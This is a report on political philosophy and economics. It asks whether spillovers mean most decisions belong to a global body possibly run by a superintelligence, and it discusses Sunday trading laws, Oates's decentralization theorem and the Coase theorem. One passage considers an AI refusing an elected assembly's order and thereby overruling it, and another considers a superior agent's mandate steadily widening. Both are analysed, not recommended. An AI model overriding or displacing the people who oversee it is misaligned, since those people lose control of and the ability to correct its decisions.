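# Does every choice that affects others belong to everyone? Spillovers, local decision and superintelligence

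## The argument and the three places where it can be resisted

Every political system has to settle which decisions belong to individuals, towns, national governments or bodies with members from all over the world. One rule, proposed in economics, law and political philosophy, assigns each decision to the group that contains everyone it affects. But people in a densely connected world affect one another all the time, so the rule seems to assign nearly every decision to a single body for all of humanity. Humanity has never been able to act as such a body. A sufficiently capable AI system might make that possible, which is why the old question of who decides what now comes up in writing about AI.

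Suppose a village votes to close its shops on Sundays. Some Sunday shoppers now drive to the next town, where the car park fills up and a few more people have to work. The village shops sell a little less over the week and order less, so a cannery in another country packs fewer tins. Shop staff who now have Sundays off go to church or to lunch, and some marry people they would not otherwise have met. The vote affects their children about as deeply as anything could, because they would never have existed without it.

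Donna, Hinnosaar and colleagues (2026) measured the nearest part of this chain in *Opening Hours and Consumer Behavior*, using location data from mobile phones. Until August 2019, North Dakota required most shops other than grocers to stay closed from midnight to noon on Sundays. Fargo and Grand Forks, two of the state's three largest cities, are on the border with Minnesota, where shops could open. After North Dakota repealed its law, Sunday-morning visits to the two Walmart stores just inside Minnesota fell by about a fifth compared with the chain's other stores in that state. Shoppers who had been crossing the border accounted for about 6% of the new Sunday-morning visits to North Dakota's Walmarts. Another 10% replaced visits to grocery stores that the law had exempted, and 8% replaced Sunday-afternoon visits.

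The law had only a small effect in the next state. The border stores had about as many different visitors each month as before, and only the timing of visits changed. The larger burden fell on shoppers in North Dakota, for whom the ban was as bad as having Walmart about 1.4 miles farther away. The links to the cannery and to the unborn children are supported only by reasoning.

Different levels of government make this decision in different places. Dutch municipalities have been free to set their own Sunday hours since 1996, and many restrict trading. In North Dakota the state decides, and retailers in the border cities were among those who pressed it to repeal the ban. England has a national rule, and Donna and colleagues note that in 2015–16 Parliament rejected a proposal to let local authorities choose.

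### The argument in four steps

An *externality* is a harm or benefit from a choice to someone who took no part in it and is neither paid nor charged for it. Extra Sunday traffic past a house in the next town is an externality of the village's vote, because the householder had no say and gets no compensation. It is also a *spillover*, an externality that crosses the border of the town, state or country where the choice was made. A shop that keeps the villager upstairs awake produces an externality but no spillover. *Jurisdiction* means both the authority to decide a matter and the territory or group that authority covers. A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any person or institution at nearly every intellectual task.

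The argument then runs as follows.

1. A decision belongs to the smallest body that contains everyone it affects.
2. Nearly every decision affects nearly everyone.
3. So nearly every decision belongs to a global body.
4. A superintelligence acting for humanity would be that body's instrument, and nearly every decision would pass through it.

The first premise is the *externality criterion*, and the inference from the first two lines to the third is the *interdependence argument*. The inference is valid as long as "affects" means the same thing both times.

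The line about superintelligence adds the practical claim that a machine could weigh everyone's interests at once. Until now, we have been able to ignore the conclusion because eight billion people cannot deliberate about one village's shop hours. Such a machine would remove that obstacle. The machine is also assumed to mean well, so the possibility that an AI might pursue its own aims is a serious but separate worry, and does not answer the argument.

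Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes how such a machine's remit could grow. A common principle places authority at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. If an agent outperformed every human institution at every task, there would always be something the higher level could do better, and Rost calls the resulting pressure to widen the agent's mandate "structural and unrelenting". As a counterweight, he cites the value that communities find in governing themselves, which can justify local decision even where a higher level would be more efficient. His case is conceptual and takes the gap in ability as given. He is fairly hopeful that good institutional design could keep the agent's scope limited, but less hopeful that citizens could contest a ruler whose reasoning they cannot follow, a problem he thinks political theory has not yet solved.

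People made most of this argument long before anyone thought of having a machine make the decisions. Pope John XXIII, in the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* (Vatican, 1963), began with the observation that national economies were merging into one world economy. He wrote that states could no longer pursue their interests in isolation, so worldwide problems called for a public authority with worldwide power, and that the moral order demanded one. Benedict XVI argued similarly in 2009. In a passage quoted in *Is Benedict in Favor of World Government?* (First Things, 2009), he moves from the "unrelenting growth of global interdependence" to the need for a reformed United Nations and a family of nations with "real teeth".

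John XXIII accepted that everyone's affairs are entangled and that some global body should exist, but not that nearly every decision belongs to it. The world authority he proposed needed the consent of all nations, and he ruled out strong nations imposing it on weak ones. It was to take up only problems too grave, vast and urgent for individual states, and it was not to take over those states' own functions.

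### Why the externality criterion attracts people

The usual example is a river. Suppose a town upstream can treat its sewage for $10 million. Treatment is worth $4 million to the town's own residents and $9 million to the town downstream, which drinks the water. Together, the two towns would get $13 million in benefits for $10 million. But the upstream council answers only to its own voters, who would lose $6 million, so it goes on dumping. A body that answered to both towns would treat the sewage.

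The council in the example need not be stupid or corrupt. The legal scholar Daniel Esty, in *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism* (1996), uses the term "structural failures" for cases like this, where the area affected doesn't match the area the regulator governs. Regulators then tend to ignore harms and benefits outside their own territory, which skews their weighing of costs against benefits. *Political Externalities, Federalism, and a Proposal for an Interstate Environmental Impact Assessment* (Hall, 2008) reports that even the strongest American advocates of state control over environmental policy concede that harms crossing state lines need federal governance. Hall adds that federal courts and regulators have had only modest success with such harms. A wide enough jurisdiction may be necessary in these cases, but it does not guarantee a good result.

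The economist Wallace Oates stated the criterion carefully in *Thinking About Environmental Federalism*, an essay for the magazine Resources. He wrote that responsibility for a public service should go to the smallest jurisdiction whose territory takes in the "relevant" benefits and costs. He used the rule mainly to defend local government, arguing that local bodies can fit a service to local tastes and conditions. He thought the central government should handle acid rain, because it drifts across borders, but that states and towns could handle drinking water and refuse disposal. He found it odd that Congress had set one air-quality standard for the whole United States, including places whose pollution stayed local.

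The interdependence argument uses the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. If drinking-water policy also affects nearly everyone, through migration, prices and the health of people not yet born, then no body smaller than the largest one there is would be adequate to decide it.

In 1927, the American philosopher John Dewey gave a deeper reason for linking authority to effects. He thought that theorists should have looked for the origin of the state in the consequences of people's dealings, rather than in somebody's will or a social instinct. Those consequences can fall on outsiders as well as on the people taking part. A conversation between two people is private until, say, one is a king, the other is his minister, and the welfare of thousands depends on what they agree. Dewey defined a *public* as the people who are so affected by the indirect consequences of others' dealings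 that someone must look after those consequences systematically. Officials are the people who do this.

His example was the blood feud. An injury and the revenge for it concerned only two parties until friends and relatives joined in, and the quarrel could then involve whole families for generations. The people drawn in formed a public and set up ways to settle the matter. On this account, the downstream town has a stake in the upstream council's decisions because they affect its water.

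Dewey also saw how the same reasoning moves decisions to higher levels of government. He described a voter who believes in local government but comes to support a national ban on alcohol because liquor from outside has made his county's ban useless. In the 1920s the American South, the traditional home of states' rights, was the chief supporter of national prohibition. If the open shops down the road spoiled a village's quiet Sunday, the village could come to support a national closing law for the same reason.

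Yet Dewey thought people could become more entangled without forming a single public with authority over everything. After the First World War, he wrote that the acts of comparatively few people now had serious consequences around the globe, and that no matching political organization existed. He thought the result was too many publics, each formed around its own set of consequences. They overlapped, and most were too scattered to recognize themselves as publics.

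### Three places to resist

Someone may accept all this about the river and still not want people on the other side of the world to decide what the village does on Sundays. They can resist the argument in three places.

One reply to the argument is to narrow what "affects" means. If any difference counts, the village's vote probably affects nearly everyone, but the river example no longer supports the criterion, because the harm there was large and the victims were easy to name. If only serious effects count, the criterion keeps its appeal, but it becomes doubtful that nearly every decision affects nearly everyone. Oates's word "relevant" leaves room for this reply, and Dewey's definition includes a threshold, which he admitted was vague. His marks of important consequences were that they reach far in space or time, recur, and cannot be repaired. Sunday closing recurs every week and reaches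 the next town but is easy to undo, so the marks do not settle even this small case. Dewey expected communities to find the line by experiment and to draw it differently at different times. A defender of the interdependence argument will answer that effects too small to notice individually can together pollute a river.

Another reply is that the vote does affect outsiders, but that this doesn't give them a claim to decide. Dewey asked his readers to consider how much Buddha, Homer, Shakespeare and Newton had influenced the life of communities, and then whether these men were officers of the state. He was warning against an inflated idea of the state, but the example applies here too. Newton's work changed nearly everyone's life, and hardly anyone thinks that everyone should have had a vote on it. People affected by a choice can have other kinds of claims. The householder beside the busy road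 might be owed a speed limit, some money or a hearing before the village council, without being owed a vote on when the village shops open. Anyone who gives this reply must still explain what entitles the villagers to decide. "They live there" is the natural answer, but it sounds rather like "it affects them most", which makes being affected the criterion again. Democratic theorists debate this point under the name of the all-affected principle.

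One can also grant that the two towns share an interest in the river but deny that a higher body has to decide about it. The plant would cost the upstream town $6 million more than it is worth to that town, and the downstream town would gain $9 million from it, so any payment between those two sums would leave both better off. Oates's *Environmental Federalism*, another essay for Resources, separates whether an externality justifies government action from which level of government should act. Congress has answered the second question inconsistently. It set national air standards in 1970, then two years later left the states to set standards for their own waters. Hall proposes a policy of assessing the environmental harm that a project in one state would do in another, which is milder than a transfer of power. Such arrangements are harder to reach among millions of people than between two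 towns, and people not yet born cannot take part in them.

This report tests these replies against nine cases from economics, law, democratic theory and writing about AI. The first involves only two districts and a park.

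## Two districts and a park: Oates's decentralization theorem

Two neighbouring districts each have a park, and people in the second district care about parks far more than people in the first. If nobody visits the other district's park, it seems sensible to let each district set its own park budget. If everyone uses both parks, each district will spend too little, for the same reason that the upstream town dumped its sewage in the river. Wallace Oates made this comparison precise in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*, and economists still start from his result when they ask which level of government should do what.

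### What the theorem says

The *decentralization theorem* is about goods that governments provide and people use locally, such as parks. Suppose central provision would save no money and there are no spillovers between jurisdictions. Then welfare will be "at least as high (and typically higher)" if each jurisdiction has its own Pareto-efficient level of the good than if they all have any uniform level. A level is *Pareto-efficient* if it can't be changed to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues quote the theorem in full in *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization* and credit it with influencing nearly all later work on the subject.

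The result is nearly obvious given its conditions. Anyone who can choose two park budgets separately can choose the same figure twice, so separate budgets can't do worse than a single one, and they do better whenever the districts want different things. The theorem assumes that each district gets its efficient level, which a corrupt or incompetent council might not provide. It compares this only with a uniform level, and leaves out a central government that sets two different budgets. If one crew could mow both parks more cheaply, or if people from one district picnic in the other, the theorem doesn't apply, and the better arrangement depends on how large these effects are.

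Two earlier ideas concerned where to draw the boundaries. In 1965 the Canadian economist Albert Breton described a *perfect mapping*, in which a government's territory matches the area that benefits from the service it provides. Under Mancur Olson's 1969 principle of *fiscal equivalence*, the people who benefit from a public service should be the people who pay for it. Taken literally, both ideas would produce many overlapping governments, one for the river and another for the park, much like Dewey's many publics. They would produce a single world government only if every service benefited everyone on Earth. Oates took the districts as given and asked what people lose when a larger government treats them all alike.

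### Putting numbers on the parks

The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate devised a small model of this choice. The two districts have equal populations, and each resident has an income of 1. A park of size g costs each resident of its district g in tax if the district pays for it alone. Residents spend what is left, x, on themselves. A resident's well-being is

(1 − λ) ln x + λ[(1 − κ) ln g(own) + κ ln g(other)]

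λ is the resident's taste for parks, and κ is the share of that taste that is for the other district's park. At κ = 0 people care only about their own park, and at κ = 0.5 they care about both equally. The logarithms mean that each addition to a park, or to private spending, is worth less than the one before.

Let the average taste be 0.1 in the first district and 0.3 in the second. Under local choice, each council does the best it can for its own residents and takes the other park as given. A council whose residents have average taste m then spends a share m(1 − κ)/(1 − mκ) of their income on its park. Without spillovers, the shares are 0.1 and 0.3. As κ rises, residents get more of their enjoyment from a park that their council doesn't control, so the council spends less. At κ = 0.5, the shares fall to about 0.05 and 0.18, although tastes haven't changed.

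A central government that must treat the districts alike builds two parks of size 0.2, the average of the two tastes. Spillovers don't change its choice, because it makes no difference which of two identical parks people enjoy.

A *tailoring planner* is a central decider that can set a different policy for each place. In this example, it sets a separate tax for each district and gives each district's park a budget of (1 − κ) times the taste of the district's residents plus κ times the taste of their neighbours. The first district pays a tax of 0.1 and the second pays 0.3, whatever the spillover.

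The table gives total welfare, the sum of average well-being in the two districts, with the sizes of the two parks in brackets.

| Spillover κ | Local choice | One uniform central level | Tailoring planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.936 (0.10, 0.30) | −1.001 (0.20, 0.20) | −0.936 (0.10, 0.30) |
| 0.25 | −1.005 (0.08, 0.24) | −1.001 (0.20, 0.20) | −0.976 (0.15, 0.25) |
| 0.5 | −1.120 (0.05, 0.18) | −1.001 (0.20, 0.20) | −0.988 (0.20, 0.20) |

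The totals are negative only because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. A difference of 0.02 is worth about 1% of everyone's income. Without spillovers, the two districts are worse off under the uniform level than under local choice, by the equivalent of about 3% of their income. With full spillovers, they are worse off under local choice, by about 6%. The uniform level becomes the better option once κ rises above about 0.24.

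The totals don't show that the districts disagree. Even at κ = 0.5, people in the first district would be better off under local choice than under the uniform level, which taxes them at 0.2 for parks they don't much want. The uniform level gives the higher total because the second district gains more than the first loses.

Larger spillovers don't always help the centre, though the table might suggest they do. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, found exceptions even when every government means well and the centre must provide the same in both regions. In his model, people benefit from their own region's spending plus a fraction of their neighbour's, so a larger spillover makes each dollar go further. This gain is greater under whichever system spends more. If demand for parks responds strongly enough to what people get for their money, the keener region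 spends so much that the two local governments together outspend the centre.

He illustrates the result with two regions whose tastes are 2 and 7. If enjoyment grows with the square root of what people receive, his formulas give budgets of 4 and 49 when the regions decide, and 20.25 for each when the centre decides. Without spillovers, local choice yields 12.5 more units of welfare than central choice. When each region gets 5% of the benefit of its neighbour's spending, the difference grows to about 13.

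This happens only where local choice is already the better system, so a rise in spillovers never becomes a reason to take a decision back from the centre. It also can't happen with logarithmic tastes like those in the table. But it shows that a new connection between places doesn't always strengthen the case for central decision. Large enough spillovers still favour the centre in his model.

### A centre that can tailor

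Without spillovers, the tailoring planner ties with the councils because it can only copy what they would have done. With any spillover, it does better than they do. At κ = 0.25 and at κ = 0.5, people in both districts are better off under the planner than under local choice.

Besley and Coate concluded that if a well-meaning central government can treat places differently, it gets the benefits of accounting for spillovers without the drawback that Oates had weighed against them. They thought the case for local decision must therefore come from faults in political institutions.

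This matters for the interdependence argument because a national ministry may find it hard to fit ten thousand parks to ten thousand neighbourhoods, but a superintelligence might not. If the only objection to central decision is that the centre treats everyone alike, the objection doesn't apply to a centre that treats them differently, and the theorem gives the village no reason to keep its Sunday vote.

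However, the planner's advantage over local choice shrinks quickly as the spillover gets smaller. It is worth nearly 7% of income at κ = 0.5, about 1.5% at κ = 0.25, and only about 0.06% at κ = 0.05. Halving the spillover cuts the gain to roughly a quarter, because a council that neglects a small effect on its neighbours sets its budget only slightly wrong, and a small error near the best budget loses little. The interdependence argument depends on the claim that nearly everything affects nearly everyone at least slightly. For slight effects, the model predicts gains so small that almost any cost of running the central system would exceed them, unless a great many such gains added up.

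To beat the councils for every spillover, the planner also needs the unusual power to tax one district more heavily than the other. If it can vary the parks but must charge everyone the same tax, total welfare without spillovers is −0.948. This is slightly worse than under local choice, because people in the first district help to pay for the second district's larger park. With the same tax for everyone, the planner does as well as the councils only when κ reaches about 0.16.

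### Why Oates expected the centre to be uniform

Oates knew that he was assuming uniformity, and he defended the assumption differently at different times. In his 1972 book he defended it as a matter of definition, in a footnote that Breton reproduces in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*. Oates reasoned that if a central government supplied each jurisdiction with exactly what its own government would have supplied, this would amount to a federal system with a decision-maker for each jurisdiction. He therefore counted a decision as centralized only if it set the same level for every jurisdiction.

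On this definition, a superintelligence that gave every village the shop hours it wanted would count as a decentralized system, which is a strange label if the villagers couldn't overrule the machine. The definition depends only on what people receive, as does the welfare formula in the park model. Neither distinguishes between a council that holds its authority by right and one whose authority the centre can take back.

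By 1999 Oates had moved to claims about how governments work. He wrote in an essay that year that local governments are closer to the people and know things about local tastes and costs that a central agency probably won't. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002), he went further and considered something very like the tailoring planner, a fully informed central government with wide powers that adjusts its services place by place. He granted that such a government was conceivable but thought it unlikely, because a central agency would struggle to find out what people in each locality want. Even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to give some areas more than others.

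Breton found the definition unconvincing and thought that we should look at what central governments do to see whether they are uniform. A country with only one level of government sends snowploughs only where snow has fallen. Canada's federal government regulates fishing on both coasts but pursues different aims in the Atlantic and the Pacific. France sets many policies nationally but lets a prefect, its official in the region, adapt them to local conditions.

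Breton also warned against assuming that a constitution has forced a uniform policy on provinces that want different ones. Canada bans capital punishment everywhere, whereas American states differ. But Canadians could have left the matter to the provinces and have not done so. They may want the same rule everywhere, as most people do for the right to a passport.

Breton's examples refute the claim that a central government has to be uniform. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim, which he attributes to the economist Paul Seabright, that centralized systems tend to be more uniform than decentralized ones. Breton replies that even where this tendency exists, it doesn't prove that people get more uniformity than they want. That's fair, but it doesn't settle how often people do get more than they want.

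The assumption still underlies almost all analyses of fiscal federalism, according to *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, a survey by Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024). They call it a useful approximation, but note that schools differ in quality and policing varies between neighbourhoods even within one city. A town council, like a central government, can provide services too uniformly.

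Of the obstacles Oates named, lack of information seems the one a superintelligence is best placed to remove. But some of the information is held by people who care how the planner will use it. Suppose the planner has to ask each district how much it likes parks, and both districts know how their answers will determine parks and taxes. Without spillovers, a district has no reason to lie, since a false answer only gets it the wrong park. At κ = 0.25 or κ = 0.5, the first district does best by saying that it doesn't care about parks, because it then pays no tax and still benefits from what the second district pays for.

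That one lie lowers total welfare under the planner to −1.011 at κ = 0.25, which is worse than under either local choice or the uniform level. At κ = 0.5 it is −1.009, much better than under local choice but slightly worse than under the uniform level. Koethenbuerger mentions a related possibility, in which regions misreport their tastes because they expect the centre to use honest answers against them, and the centre ends up providing uniform services as a result.

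A machine wouldn't have to rely on what people tell it. Donna and colleagues used the movements of North Dakotans' phones to work out how much they minded the Sunday closing law. A planner could likewise count visits to the parks. People who knew that their visits set their taxes might stay away, but they would miss an afternoon in the park, whereas they would lose nothing by giving a false answer on a form. So better inference should shrink the problem, though it's harder to say whether it would eliminate it, especially for tastes that people seldom act on.

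Pressure for equal treatment is a different kind of obstacle because it comes from the public. People in the first district may resent having the smaller park even if they pay only a quarter of the total tax. Even a planner who knew their tastes perfectly would have to deal with that resentment. The strength of this pressure probably depends on the service. Besley and Coate point out that nobody thinks equal treatment requires equal spending on flood defences in a coastal district and a landlocked one. Parks, schools and shop hours are easier to compare, so people could feel insulted by a difference even if it was efficient.

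### When an assembly gives the orders

The argument so far assumes that the central decider wants the best for everyone. Weingast, in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, calls theories of decentralization that make this assumption "first generation". Second-generation theories model how voters and politicians would use the powers that a constitution gives them. Besley and Coate analyzed their two districts this way and restored much of the case for local choice.

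In their central government, each district elects one representative to an assembly. The assembly can build parks of different sizes, but everyone pays the same tax. Each district therefore pays only half the cost of its own park, so it has a reason to want a bigger one than it would buy with only its own money.

One way an assembly may handle this badly is that a bare majority takes what it wants at everyone else's expense. Because their model has only two representatives, Besley and Coate represent this by giving one of them, chosen at random, complete control. Without spillovers, a representative who shares the second district's average taste spends 0.6 on that district's park and nothing on the first district's. A representative of the first district spends 0.2 on its own park and nothing on the second district's. Each district therefore gets either too much park or none, depending on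 which representative is chosen.

Spillovers reduce the conflict because the winner now gets some enjoyment from the loser's park. At κ = 0.25, total welfare averages −1.128, still far below the −1.005 of local choice. The assembly yields higher total welfare than the councils only when κ exceeds about 0.42, compared with about 0.24 for the uniform but well-meaning centre.

In other, more cooperative assemblies, members look for the policy that is best for all the representatives taken together. Voters can anticipate this compromise and elect someone who likes parks more than they do. Without spillovers, and assuming that the median voter in each district has the average taste, the first district elects a representative with a taste of about 0.14 and the second elects one with a taste of about 0.56. Total spending on parks rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and welfare falls to −1.060, which is lower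 than if the centre had built two identical parks.

These faults appear even when the districts are identical. In Oates's analysis, two identical districts lose nothing when the centre gives both the same policy. In Besley and Coate's, local choice is better as long as spillovers are small, because sharing the bill distorts the assembly's decisions. When Besley and Coate simulated districts with different tastes, larger differences raised the level of spillover at which centralizing became worthwhile. This is the same trade-off that Oates described, but it arises for a political reason.

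Separate taxes for each district would stop one district from charging half its park to the other. But they would also let a ruling majority tax away the other district's entire income. Besley and Coate suspect that this danger explains why federations so often insist on uniform tax codes. Yet the benevolent planner who tailors spending to each district needed separate taxes to do better than the councils at every level of spillover.

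An AI that took its instructions from a human assembly would inherit these faults if the majority could order particular parks. A perfectly obedient machine would spend 0.6 in the second district and nothing in the first if told to. It might build the park cheaply and stop anyone from stealing the bricks, but that wouldn't correct the fault in the order.

The assembly could instead give a general instruction, such as to do what is best for everyone in both districts, counting each person equally. The machine could then act as a tailoring planner. The districts could still fight over how the machine measured their tastes and who could amend the instruction, since the outcome would depend on both. The districts also might not agree to the instruction at all. At κ = 0.5, people in the second district do better on average under the assembly ruled by a random winner, at −0.688, than under the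 tailoring planner, at −0.733. The assembly's flat tax makes the first district pay half of whatever the two parks cost, and the planner would end that.

A machine could also refuse an order that robbed one district for the benefit of the other. That would avoid the fault, but it would overrule the elected assembly. Besley and Coate's argument therefore still applies when AI replaces officials, to the extent that people keep detailed control of what the AI does. The more an AI is insulated from the assembly, the more the outcome depends on the AI's own judgement.

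### What has happened when governments decentralized

Some of the best evidence for the theorem's basic idea comes from reforms within one country. Agrawal and colleagues describe a reform in Bolivia that gave localities larger grants and more control over which projects to fund. Investment then more closely matched the needs suggested by local conditions. In Norway, the national government relaxed its rules on how municipalities had to divide their grant among services, and spending began to reflect local demand. The Norwegian case is the cleaner test because the total grant stayed fixed and the main change was the freedom to divide it.

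Both reforms support the claim that local bodies respond to local tastes. They are weaker evidence on whether people ended up better off, and in poorer countries the record is mixed. In Malawi, village chiefs directed subsidies more efficiently than a centralized scheme did. In Pakistan, handing irrigation to farmers' organizations coincided with more water theft and a distribution that favoured large landowners. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that research has dampened the optimism about decentralization common in the 1990s and early 2000s. A council captured by the district's richest families will not build the park that its residents want, and the theorem assumes that such capture does not happen.

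Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues report similarly mixed results. Studies have linked decentralization to better water supply in Kenya and lower infant mortality in Argentina. But in Vietnam, public services mostly improved after the country abolished its elected district councils.

None of these studies compares local government with a central planner who tailors policy to each district, since no country has had one. The closest thing to a test is a set of calculations about the COVID-19 pandemic. Infection rates and the cost of closing businesses differed from place to place, which favoured local variation, but the virus crossed every border. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate that over two-thirds of American deaths in the first wave could have been prevented if the whole country had adopted measures like those of the earliest and strictest states. Other models, which also counted the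 economic cost, favoured central decisions that varied by region. These results describe what a well-informed government could have done. Agrawal and colleagues find the case for central but regionally targeted policy strong because spillovers are at the heart of an epidemic, a reason that does not apply to most decisions about parks.

There may also be ways to make local politicians care about neighbouring districts without taking the decision away from local government. Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues extended Oates's theorem to cases with spillovers and argued that local provision can still be better if voters elect their local governments, which keeps those governments responsive, and national party leaders control who may stand for local office. A mayor who owes the nomination to a national party has a reason not to annoy that party's voters in the next town. The researchers compared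 education and health in 135 countries over 30 years, and the results supported the combination. Countries that combine local elections with strong national parties may differ from others in many ways, so the comparison suggests, but can't establish, that this arrangement leads local governments to take their neighbours into account.

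## The doctor and the confectioner: paying for a spillover without moving the decision

National party leaders can make a mayor care about the next town, and so can money. Outsiders can pay a town to change its plans, or a higher government can charge the town for harm it does and share the cost of benefits it provides. In each case the town still decides. Economists often explain the idea with a quarrel between two Londoners over noise from a kitchen.

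Frederick Bridgman, confectioner to Queen Victoria, had his business in Wigmore Street. His kitchen had two large marble mortars for pounding sugar, almonds and meat, and one had been there for at least fifty years. Octavius Sturges, a physician, took a house round the corner in 1865. The noise of the pounding didn't trouble him until 1873, when he built a consulting room at the end of his garden, against the kitchen wall, and found he couldn't listen properly to his patients' chests.

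The legal historian Simpson (1996) found from the sworn statements that the two men had tried to settle. Sturges complained in person and then through his solicitor. Bridgman moved the sugar-pounding to before half past nine and tried to avoid the hours from eleven to one, but said that he could do no more and stay in business. Sturges sued, and *Sturges v Bridgman* reached the appeal court in 1879. Bridgman argued that he had made the noise for so long that he had acquired a right to make it. The judges disagreed, because for most of that time nobody had had legal grounds to stop him.

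The court ordered Bridgman not to use the mortars in ways or at times that disturbed the doctor. The trial judge had given him time to make alterations, guessing that a skilful mechanic could quieten the machines. The judge seems to have guessed right, since the business stayed where it was until about 1890.

### Who is harming whom

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, used the case to argue that the problem of harm is "reciprocal". Protecting the doctor would harm the confectioner, so the court had to choose which of them could harm the other. Coase concluded that economists had been asking the wrong question when they asked how to restrain the person who does the harm.

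In another of Coase's cases, a householder's chimneys began to smoke after his neighbours built a higher wall beside them and stacked timber on their roof. A jury blamed the neighbours and awarded him £40. The appeal judges reversed the verdict, and one said the householder had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires. Coase thought both sides caused it, since removing either the wall or the fires would have kept the rooms free of smoke.

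The same is true of the village that closes its shops on Sundays. If a higher government orders the shops to open, it helps the shoppers and takes away the villagers' quiet day. Coase's point means that an effect on outsiders can't by itself show that the village should give way, or who should decide. It doesn't refute the externality criterion, because a body that represents both groups can weigh both losses. It should count the losses of everyone the central order affects, including those it overrules.

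Simpson thought Coase had stretched the ordinary idea of causing harm too far. Women could prevent some street assaults by staying at home at night. Even if that were the cheapest solution, it would hardly settle who ought to change their behaviour. Coase's argument is more convincing when both activities are innocent, as they were in Wigmore Street and are in the village.

Simpson also named people the lawyers had left out, including Bridgman's employees, Sturges's patients and the Queen. The ruling could have affected all of them a little. On a literal reading of the externality criterion, the case belonged to a body that represented them too.

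### Bargaining around the judge

Coase's best-known claim is that, in some conditions, the kitchen will be used the same way whichever man wins. Suppose the noise costs Sturges £60 a year, and keeping the mortars where they are is worth £100 a year to Bridgman. If Sturges has a right to quiet, Bridgman can buy Sturges's consent for between £60 and £100 a year and keep pounding. If Bridgman has a right to make noise, Sturges will offer him at most £60 a year to stop, so Bridgman will refuse and keep pounding.

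Now suppose that Bridgman could move the mortars to another wall for £20 a year. If Sturges has the right, Bridgman moves them at his own expense. If Bridgman has the right, Sturges pays him to move them. The ruling determines who pays, but either way the two men find the cheapest solution themselves. Economists call this result the *Coase theorem*. It assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that the law is clear about who has which right.

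Simpson doubted that either man thought of buying the other's consent. Each believed he was already in the right, and people don't usually offer money for what they think is theirs. They negotiated over hours and machinery, and Simpson compared such adjustments to the way people avoid bumping into each other on a pavement. *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?* (2016) judges that Simpson won his dispute with Coase. His criticism weakens the claim that neighbours trade rights as if in a market. It weakens the case for local settlement less, because people can settle a quarrel without a market, and Bridgman had already changed his hours before anyone went to court.

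### Charging for harm and sharing the cost of benefits

A *Pigouvian tax*, named after the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm they do to others. In the river example, a higher government could charge the upstream town $9 million for dumping, the amount of harm it does downstream. Building the treatment plant would leave the town only $6 million worse off, so the council would build it. The council would still decide, and a town where treatment was unusually expensive could go on dumping and pay the tax.

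Coase showed that even a tax equal to the damage can give a bad result. In his example, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. A $100 tax leads the factory to spend $90 on preventing the smoke, even though the residents could have avoided the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. To set a better tax, officials would need to know a great deal about what each resident wanted and could do, and Coase couldn't imagine how anyone would collect that information. According to Simpson, Pigou had come to similar doubts by 1937, because economists had never attempted the measurements that such taxes would require.

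When the effect on outsiders is a benefit, the centre can pay instead. A *matching grant* is a central payment that covers a fixed share of what a local body chooses to spend. Suppose a park would cost 100 and be worth 80 to the town and 50 to people outside it. The total benefit is 130, so the park is worth building, but the town would lose 20 if it paid alone, so it refuses. If the centre pays 50/130 of the cost, or about 38, the town pays about 62 for a park worth 80 to it, so it builds.

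Any grant above 20 would have changed the town's mind, but a grant of 50/130 of the cost gives it the right incentive whatever the park costs. The town gets 80/130 of the benefit and pays 80/130 of the bill, so it gains whenever the total benefit exceeds the total cost, and only then. If the park cost 140, the town would pay about 86 for a benefit of 80, and it would rightly refuse. The centre only has to know how the benefit is divided between the town and everyone else, not the cost, which the town probably knows better.

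The centre could also order the town to build the park. Here is what each side gains or loses, assuming the outsiders who benefit pay for the grant.

| Arrangement | Town | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town refuses to build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre orders the town to build and pay | −20 | +50 | +30 |
| Matching grant of 50/130 | +18.5 | +11.5 | +30 |

The order and the grant produce the same park, but the order makes the town worse off than if it had built nothing.

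The grant can go wrong if the centre misjudges the benefits. If it wrongly thought the park was worth 120 to outsiders, it would pay 60% of the cost, and the town would agree to a park costing up to 200. The town has an incentive to encourage that mistake. If the park could be any size, the right share depends on who benefits from the last bit of spending, and that may change as the park grows.

Taxes and grants also imply different starting rights. A tax on dumping implies that the upstream town owes its neighbours clean water, whereas a grant for the park implies that the park is a favour to them. Either one needs a government with authority over both places to set the rate and collect the money, but this is a much smaller job than deciding where every park should go.

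### Why bargains fail

Sturges and Bridgman shared a wall, but most people who affect one another have never met. To make a bargain, someone has to find the other parties, tell them what is on offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When smoke drifts over thousands of people, these *transaction costs* can easily exceed the gains from a bargain.

Coase accepted that a government might do better in such cases. He called it "a super-firm" because, like a company's managers, it can rearrange activities by giving orders instead of buying consent. But a government has no competitor to keep its costs down, and its general rules will apply to some cases they don't fit. Coase thought intervening would often cost more than the harm it prevented, and that people should then do nothing about the harm. This probably applies to the unsold tins at the foreign cannery.

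Even when negotiating is easy, people may behave strategically. If a deal needs everyone's consent, one person can hold out for most of the gain. Coase noticed that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to make the farmer next door pay him to reduce it. He thought this would change only the size of the payment, but a town whose neighbours had once paid it not to build an incinerator might well propose another in order to be paid again.

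The starting allocation of rights also determines who gets paid, and it can change the result of the bargain. A poor town may accept an incinerator for a sum that a rich town would refuse, and people often demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it.

Private information is a deeper obstacle, because it can prevent a worthwhile deal between just two people even if negotiating costs nothing. Suppose Sturges has the right to quiet. The lowest price he would accept for giving it up could be anything from £0 to £100, and so could the most that Bridgman would pay, but each man knows only his own figure. Sturges has a reason to overstate his, and Bridgman to understate his. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal in such a case if either side may walk away and nobody else puts in money.

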